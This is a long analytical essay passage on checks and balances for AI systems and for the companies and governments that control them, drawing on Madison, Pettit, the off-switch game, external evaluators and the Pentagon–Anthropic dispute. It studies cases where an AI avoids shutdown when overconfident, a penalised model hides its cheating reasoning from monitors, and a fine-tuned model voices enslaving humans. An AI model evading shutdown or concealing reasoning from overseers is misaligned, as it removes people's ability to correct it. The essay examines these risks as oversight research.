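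Some of Pettit's critics reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. They argue that a slave whose master will certainly never interfere can do everything a free person can. Others say that almost nobody could be free by Pettit's standard, because a large enough group of ordinary citizens could always combine to oppress the rest. The point about likelihood is stronger for an AI than for a slave owner, because a slave owner may change his mind, while a model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them. But people would then depend on whoever can change the weights.

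Pettit's objection gives a reason for checks that Madison's argument does not. The rule for weighing checks counts only harm, so it justifies no checks when q is zero. Someone who agrees with Pettit would want them anyway, much as patients who trust their doctor still want the right to refuse treatment. These checks would have to let people contest the AI's decisions and win, whether or not the AI thought they should.

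### Why a good AI might leave its off switch alone

An AI that wanted the best for people might welcome checks for its own reasons. Yudkowsky expected this of a Friendly AI that knew it could develop a fault. He thought an equally intelligent programmer would reach the same conclusions about safeguards as the AI, provided the programmer was a "professional paranoid" who worried about real malfunctions rather than betrayal.

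Yudkowsky also worked out how such an AI could learn from its programmers' statements about things it could not yet verify. In his example, the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects a 90% chance that the programmers will say so if this is true, and a 0.01% chance if it is false. If they do say so, its confidence should rise from 10% to 99.9%. The increase is large because the AI believes its programmers hardly ever affirm something false. If it thought there was a 10% chance of them doing so, the same statement would raise its confidence only to 50%.

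Yudkowsky acknowledged that this is circular, because the AI relies partly on the programmers to tell it how reliable they are. It can test their reliability against experience, but he warned that if it began with a reason to think their statements worthless, reassurance might never change its mind.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the same question with a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an action that could be good or bad for a human. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, letting the human decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants only what is good for the human, so it has the motives of an angel, but it is uncertain what would be good.

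Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always knows whether the action is good, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The robot's own goal therefore gives it a reason to leave the switch alone and accept the human's decision.

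Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the robot's other options, and strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The result depends on the human's choice giving the robot information about the action. If the robot were switched off at random, it would do at least as well by deciding for itself whether to act or switch off.

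Real overseers make mistakes. If the human judges correctly with probability r, deferring is worth

0.6 × r × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 20 = 14r − 8

This is above zero as long as r exceeds about 57%, so a robot this uncertain would accept a fairly poor overseer. A more confident robot is harder to satisfy:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who is right 95% of the time | Defer to a perfect human |
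|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2.0 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

At 99% confidence, the robot does better by acting than by deferring to a human who is right 95% of the time. By its own estimate, only about one action in a hundred would be bad, while the human would wrongly block one good action in twenty. With these payoffs, the robot stops deferring to this human once its confidence passes about 97.4%. At 99%, it would defer only to a human who was right more than 98% of the time.

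A confident robot is sometimes right to ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch. But a robot with unjustified confidence makes the same calculation. Suppose a robot is 99% confident when the evidence justifies only 60%. It acts and loses 2 on average, whereas deferring would have gained 5.3.

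Designers could encourage a robot to defer by making it less confident than the evidence warrants, but it would then do less good. In the paper's simulations, this loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent is difficult to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. They also acknowledge that the human is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

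Learning creates a longer-term problem that Yudkowsky calls fully updated deference. Once an AI has learned everything it thinks its overseers can teach it about what they want, its uncertainty is no longer a reason to defer to them. Bad programming could have a similar effect much earlier. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors in an AI's model of human preferences can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey recommended looking for designs that would obey such commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the system works correctly.

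Later work has made the model more realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics are enough to determine what the robot will do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. Even an AI helping a perfectly rational human may then sometimes avoid being switched off. For example, an AI that knows certain files contain a virus might prefer to delete them without asking if it expects a human who doesn't know about the virus to stop it.

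The game gives a well-meaning AI a reason to accept correction. But the robot still decides whether to defer, and it leaves the switch working only while it estimates that this is better for the human. Pettit would probably not call that a check. Madison might have compared the robot to a president who obeys Congress only when he thinks Congress probably knows best.

### Whether distrust makes good agents worse

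Checks could also damage the values they are meant to back up. In his 1997 article *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues*, the economist Bruno Frey argued that laws built on distrust risk destroying people's goodwill towards the state. He agreed that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation, but thought it should also convey trust in citizens and politicians and give citizens an active part in decisions.

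Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) applied this to the usual case for strict constitutions, including Brennan and Buchanan's point that harm grows faster than misconduct. They objected that this case ignores how a constitution for knaves affects people who aren't knaves. In the rule for weighing checks, the checks themselves would raise q, the chance of a bad agent. With the earlier illustrative figures, the designer would be better off without checks if they raised q from 2% to more than 3%.

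Frey's evidence came largely from Switzerland. He found less tax evasion in cantons where citizens could vote directly on public decisions, which fits his theory, although those cantons may differ in other ways. In *Institutions and Morale*, Frey also reported that just over half of the residents interviewed in one Swiss village said they would accept a nuclear waste site, but only about a quarter did when the interviewers added an offer of compensation. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a similar effect in Haifa, where six day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and remained high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently came to see the fine as a price for extra childcare.

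These results are good evidence that incentives can backfire, but most of them concern payments and fines, which Madison's system of rival offices mostly doesn't use. A veto, for example, doesn't fine legislators for passing a bad bill. Frey's survey of the wider evidence also found cases in which outside intervention strengthened people's own motivation, and concluded that crowding out outweighs the ordinary effect of incentives only in specific cases. *In defense of knavish constitutions*, a *Public Choice* article, argues that politics turns people into knaves under any constitution, and that constitutions with guardrails cultivate virtue better than those without.

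Frey's argument depends on people noticing that the law distrusts them and changing in response. AIs may not take offence at being distrusted if Yudkowsky was right that they have no evolved tendency to resent low status. A model with fixed weights also keeps the same values however closely people watch it, although its behaviour in a particular conversation may depend on whether it thinks anyone is watching. Its values are more likely to change if developers use the results of a check to train it.

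Penalties can lead a model to hide its cheating. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that penalised a model's written reasoning. The model used 61% fewer terms associated with cheating, but the share of its cheating that it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. It resembles a tax cheat learning what inspectors look for more than a citizen losing public spirit, since it may never have had a good motive for the penalty to crowd out. Developers can avoid this particular problem by reading a model's reasoning without rewarding or penalising it, so that the model has less to gain from hiding anything.

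Some risk would remain. Descriptions of AI in the training text affect how later models behave, so accounts of developers treating their models as suspects might eventually influence those models' successors. Nobody has shown that this effect is large enough to matter, and the same text would presumably include developers' explanations of why they use checks.

### Values and oversight as insurance for each other

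Claude's constitution asks for both good values and acceptance of oversight, and Anthropic treats each as insurance against a failure to instil the other. If training gives Claude subtly bad values, people can still correct it as long as it doesn't undermine their oversight. If training fails to make Claude accept oversight, good values should still lead it to treat people decently. Claude may openly refuse an instruction it disagrees with, as a conscientious objector would, but the constitution asks it not to resist correction by lying, sabotage or escape.

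In the constitution, Anthropic also asks for firmer deference than the off-switch game produces. Claude's commitment to safety is not supposed to depend on its other values or on doubts about its own judgment, so it should keep deferring even when it feels certain. Anthropic accepts that Claude will therefore sometimes defer when it is right.

In the game, an AI that is justifiably 99% confident loses about 0.3 on average by deferring to a 95% reliable human. If the AI is 99% confident but the evidence justifies only 60%, deferring gains 7.3. A chance of just over 4% that the AI's confidence is misplaced in this way is therefore enough to make deferring worthwhile. A perfectly calibrated AI would already have lowered its confidence to allow for that chance. The firm commitment to defer is for an AI that has failed to do so.

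Claude's good values and its acceptance of oversight can each make up for a failure in the other, but not if the same flaw in training spoils both. Two AI checkers with identical blind spots have the same problem, because neither can catch the errors the other misses.

There are good reasons to expect an AI's kindness and its willingness to accept correction to share a cause. The same company trains both into the same network, and one document describes them both. Anthropic wrote when it announced the constitution that explaining its reasons makes the document more likely to cultivate good values during training. If a model learned to recite those reasons without adopting them, it could sound both kind and willing to accept correction while being neither. A reward-seeking model would also show both traits as long as its graders rewarded them, and might drop both at the same time.

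An experiment from 2025 suggests how this could happen. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects and to say that AIs should enslave humans. One narrow fault in training had damaged both its apparent values and its attitude to human control. The researchers caused the fault deliberately, and a model's statements about enslaving people are weak evidence of what it would do. Still, the result counts against the hope that an AI's values and its acceptance of human control would fail independently.

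The insurance probably works better against some failures than others. Good values are broad and hard to specify, while an instruction not to resist being switched off is fairly simple. An AI could easily absorb a mistaken view about how to divide medical care between the young and the old, for example, and still let people correct it. Kavka's angels make this kind of error, which is a fault in the content of their values. The insurance is much weaker if the AI has learned to please its graders or to play a part, because accepting oversight would then be part of the performance.

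Developers could measure some of this by training models to have various bad values and testing whether they still accept shutdown, although a model that detected the test might behave well only during it. They can also add a check that does not come from training, such as controlling the model's power and access permissions from computers it cannot reach. Those computers may have security flaws, but a mistake in the model's training would not have caused them.

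## Who restrains the people who hold the controls

Even if a check on an AI runs on computers the AI cannot reach, somebody still controls those computers. Madison wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. AI safety mostly deals with the first task, with developers as the government and AI systems as the governed. Developers who succeeded at it would have a large and very capable workforce that did only what they wanted, which would make the developers harder to control.

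### How a controlled AI adds to its owner's power

Suppose a company has an AI that can do the work of 10,000 skilled employees but sometimes ignores its instructions. The company would hesitate to use it for anything illegal, because the AI might bungle the job or reveal it. Then the company's engineers learn to control the AI by cutting off its access to the outside world, monitoring everything it writes, and shutting down any copy that disobeys. These measures make the public much safer from the AI, but they also let the company give it illegal orders with less risk of exposure. Some of 10,000 human employees would have refused such orders or reported them to a newspaper, while the AI cannot report anything.

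An extra term in the formula for the remaining loss shows when this matters. Let w be the chance that the owner would seriously abuse an obedient AI, and M the harm that would result. If the owner can abuse the AI only to the extent that the controls work, the expected loss is

q × (1 − e) × L + w × e × M

With the earlier illustrative figures (q = 0.02 and L = 1,000), the loss without any controls is 20. If w is 5% and M is 200, perfect control reduces the loss to 10. If M is 600, perfect control raises it to 30, which is worse than having no controls. Checks on the owner that prevented half of the abuse would cut the loss from 30 to 15, so the value of controlling an AI can depend on the checks its owner faces. The formula is crude, since a partly controlled AI may already be very useful to a bad owner, in which case better control adds less danger than these figures suggest.

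Value alignment leaves the same gap if the values are the owner's. An AI that sincerely wants whatever its owner wants needs no monitoring, so it would be cheaper to run than a restrained AI and at least as dangerous to everyone else. Bostrom describes two delegation problems, one between the sponsor and the developers and one between the developers and the AI. Solving both gives the sponsor an AI that does what the sponsor wants, but it doesn't solve Madison's problem, which is between the public and the sponsor.

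A developer could instead train an AI to refuse orders that would help anyone seize power. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse such orders even from Anthropic. This might stop a rogue employee or a customer, but it is a much weaker restraint on the company as a whole, which can train a new version that obeys. And the more firmly an AI resists its owner, the harder it is for the owner to correct it if its values turn out to be bad.

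### Conflict of interest or error

In May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticised the plans of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later MIRI) in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003). Yudkowsky had written that any regulations Congress adopted would probably be unworkable, and that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get an AI's values right. Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and that the organisations that owned them, rather than the researchers, would set the values. He expected companies to choose profit and governments to choose political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could make these organisations protect everybody's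 interests.

Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that there was "nothing to fight over" because giving an AI any chosen set of values was extremely hard, and anyone who understood enough to do it could also give the AI values that represented humanity fairly. Such a person would hardly use that knowledge for something as "small and mean" as profit. Anyone who understood less would lose control of the AI and die along with everyone else.

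This argument holds only if people can specify an AI's values either perfectly or not at all. But developers can now build models that mostly do what they want without having solved ethics or the theory of AI. An owner can profit from such a model, and other people can reasonably object to what the owner does with it.

Hibbard also saw that conflicts of interest can cause errors, writing in a later email in the same thread that even well-meaning institutions might fatally compromise safety "for mildly selfish motives". If a company cuts its testing short to release a model before a competitor does, and accidentally destroys something as a result, its interest in winning helped cause the accident.

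Yudkowsky listed six assumptions he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected them all. Hibbard denied holding several of them, such as the idea that it is easy to give an AI good values. Their most important disagreement was about speed. Yudkowsky was worried about a "hard takeoff", in which one AI rapidly improves itself until nobody can restrain it. He said he might dismiss slower, less powerful programs as "ordinary politics". Hibbard expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, with years or decades more before intelligence increased very quickly. He thought this would give the public time to see the danger coming and demand regulation.

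Hibbard's timetable has been more accurate so far. AI systems took about two decades to become able to do much skilled work, and they improved over several years, in public view and at several companies at once. But developers got remarkably far by training models mostly on text, which counts strongly against his reason for expecting the delay. He believed that a machine could not reason intelligently about horses until it had connected the word to how horses look, sound, smell and feel.

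Yudkowsky's sudden leap has not happened, but AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and it guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, less than a year away. Hibbard may have been right that there would be a slow period, but it may be ending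 before governments have made much use of it.

Yudkowsky was also right that people might create AI with enormous computing power and little understanding of what they were making. Hibbard trusted government inspectors to judge whether an AI was safe, as they do with nuclear plants, but nobody can yet do this reliably for AI.

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to describe one regulation in enough detail to enforce it. Hibbard proposed that any learning machine capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second must start with human happiness as its only goal. The machine would recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky's later example of an AI that covers the galaxy in smiling faces shows what could go wrong with this goal. The threshold is also outdated, since one advanced AI chip can now perform roughly that many simple operations a second.

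Hibbard's ideas about enforcement have lasted better. He suggested restricting the most powerful chips, licensing private projects, placing inspectors in their design teams, and requiring the designers to prove that they were following the rules. Yudkowsky objected that day that democracy does not make anyone infallible, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand "how little it knows". This is a fair warning about badly informed regulators, but it is no reason to trust owners, who may know more and still want the wrong things.

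### Constitutions for AI companies

Within about a week of Anthropic publishing Claude's constitution in January 2026, the political economist Andy Hall argued that it was not a constitution. In Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), Hall pointed out that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. These are close to the legislative, judicial and executive powers that Madison wanted to keep apart. The document sets out how Claude should behave, but gives nobody outside Anthropic a way to stop the company from breaking its own principles.

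Hall compared Anthropic to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who believed in religious tolerance and the abolition of torture. Frederick created no institutions to preserve these beliefs, so his successors did not have to share them. A takeover, a stock market listing or a new chief executive could similarly change Anthropic's values.

Hall found an alternative in England after the revolution of 1688. Kings had often broken the terms of their loans, so lenders charged them high interest. After the revolution, major changes to taxes or loans needed Parliament's consent. Parliament also committed itself to funding the state and could credibly threaten to remove a king who cheated, so both sides had reasons to keep the bargain.

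As a first step, Hall proposed an outside board of five to seven people whose only task would be to prevent an AI dictatorship, whether by a company, a government or an AI. The board would have a contractual right to see safety tests and internal deliberations. It could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. To answer the objection that a restrained company would lose to its rivals, Hall suggested that Anthropic could promise to accept outside review once OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same.

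The 90-day delay would give the board the means Madison wanted each office to have, and Hall insists that the company must not be able to dismiss the enforcer or rewrite the contract on its own. The board's motive is less clear. A mandate defines board members' duty but gives them nothing to lose by neglecting it, and they might come to like the people they oversee. The employees' petition looks more promising, since engineers are likely to notice a danger early and may not want to be responsible for it. However, many of them own shares in the company.

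Anthropic has adopted a different part of Hall's work. In a later post, Free Systems reported that Anthropic was using his "Dictatorship eval", under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", to train and test Claude. This may make Claude less likely to help undermine democracy, but it puts no new limit on Anthropic.

Hall's board would be what Madison called an auxiliary precaution. The law professor Gilad Abiri is more concerned with the primary control, dependence on the people. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Abiri complains that Claude works in dozens of countries according to values chosen by a team in San Francisco. Anthropic had already tried an alternative in 2023, when it asked about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. The result overlapped with the company's own constitution by roughly 50%. A model trained on the public's version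 was less biased on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri notes that the 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment.

The experiment shows that public participation is practical, but it gave the public no power, since Anthropic could ignore the result. A government with the power to change AI constitutions could use it to protect the public, but it could also make every model favour the party in office. Lawfare warns that regulators will probably try to amend these constitutions, because they shape how models behave.

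### Counting AI as a separate power

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) make a more ambitious proposal, which is to divide power among people, states, enterprises and AI systems. They argue that existing law treats AI as a product, platform or infrastructure, and so misses the power that some systems have. They count an AI system as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. For example, a bank treats a fraud detector's output as a decision when it freezes a customer's account because the detector flagged it. This does not require the AI to be conscious, just as the law can treat a company as an actor without assuming that it has a mind.

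Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues follow five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic (over what counts as knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. They want to balance these powers through a federal arrangement with many centres of authority, each able to check the others. Their proposal assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, and they leave authoritarian states to a separate inquiry.

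Treating AI as an actor helps when a system causes harm that nobody ordered and nobody can fully explain. It helps less when the AI's owner controls it well. Such an AI lacks the separate will that Madison wanted for each branch, because the company that owns it chooses almost everything about it and can replace it. Counting the two as separate powers would make power look more divided than it is, when the company has only become stronger. An AI outside its owner's control would have a will of its own, but no obvious reason to use it for the public's benefit.

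In *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, Mann (2026) applies that idea within a single system and asks what happens when one algorithm sets its own rules, carries them out and judges the results. Splitting these jobs among separate parts could catch mistakes, but it would restrain the system's owner only if someone else ran at least one of the parts.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A voluntary version of Hibbard's embedded inspectors now exists. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic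 supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic could, however, have vetoed METR's October review of the company's risk report.

OpenAI made similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

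METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic shows what such access can achieve. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed roughly fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

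These terms prevent the company from hiding a bad verdict. They also mean that readers who cannot check the evidence must trust METR instead of Anthropic. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is sensible, since publishing research secrets could intensify the race, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Unlike METR, Congress could demand the evidence without the company's consent, and its members might win votes by doing so.

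METR has used its freedom to publish unwelcome findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR can say so publicly, but it cannot delay a release. Pennsylvania's council of censors had much the same weakness, because the legislature did not have to correct the abuses the council documented. METR's reports at least appear within weeks or months, while the people responsible are still in their jobs and can be embarrassed.

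METR's motives are harder to judge. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, which makes the comparison with bank supervisors misleading, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

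Madison's concern with pay and appointments also applies to METR. It does fairly well on pay, because it took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, although it did accept free use of Anthropic's models. It does badly on appointments, because Anthropic invited it. Still, METR has a reason to be tough, because nobody would value an evaluator that never found anything. Anthropic would also look guilty if it expelled METR after a damaging report. METR's work with OpenAI may make it less dependent on either company, but any blind spot in its methods could affect the oversight of both.

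### Audits required by law

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law signed in July 2026 as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. These companies will no longer decide entirely for themselves whether to accept outside scrutiny, and they will not be able to end the audits because of an unfavorable result.

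This answers Gyges's complaint about revocable authority, but it doesn't guarantee that auditors will want to find problems. In financial audits, companies pay the auditors, who therefore have some reason to keep their clients happy. They also have reason to be strict, because they fear lawsuits and losing their reputations. If AI audits work similarly, much will depend on whether anyone can punish an auditor who approves a company that later causes serious harm.

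AI auditors will also have less to work with. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but whether a model that passed them is safe is a research question that a legal deadline won't settle.

The deadline may be too late. The start of 2028 comes about 18 months after the signing of the law. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the earlier rate, it will make as much progress in that time as it used to make in about three years.

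### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The strongest evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that there was nothing to fight over is a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic. In February 2026, as Abiri recounts, the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never publicly given to an American company, and Anthropic sued.

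The restrictions came from a contract, not from Claude's constitution, since Anthropic had said that models for the military would not necessarily be trained on the constitution. They had less practical effect than either side might have expected. According to Abiri, US forces kept using Claude to help identify targets in Iran even after a government-wide ban, because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. This fits the *Digital Gorilla* criterion of a system that others cannot easily bypass, although Claude was adding to the military's power and not acting on its own.

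On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

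The government's argument has some force, because an army cannot safely depend on a system that its supplier might change or restrict during a war. But a developer needs influence over a model to correct it if it misbehaves, and the same influence allows the developer to refuse a government that wants to misuse the model. Training a model to refuse certain orders is also a form of influence, so a customer who wants complete obedience will see the model's good values as interference by the developer.

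For a while, then, a company checked the state. Its contract gave it the means to do so, and its principles and reputation gave it the motive. Madison would have had little faith in this arrangement, because nothing obliges Anthropic to keep refusing. Abiri similarly objects that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on the courage of one chief executive. Congress could write both of Anthropic's restrictions into law, so that they applied no matter which company supplied the AI. It could enforce them through its control of the military's budget, though it would probably be more willing to do so when the president belonged to the other party.
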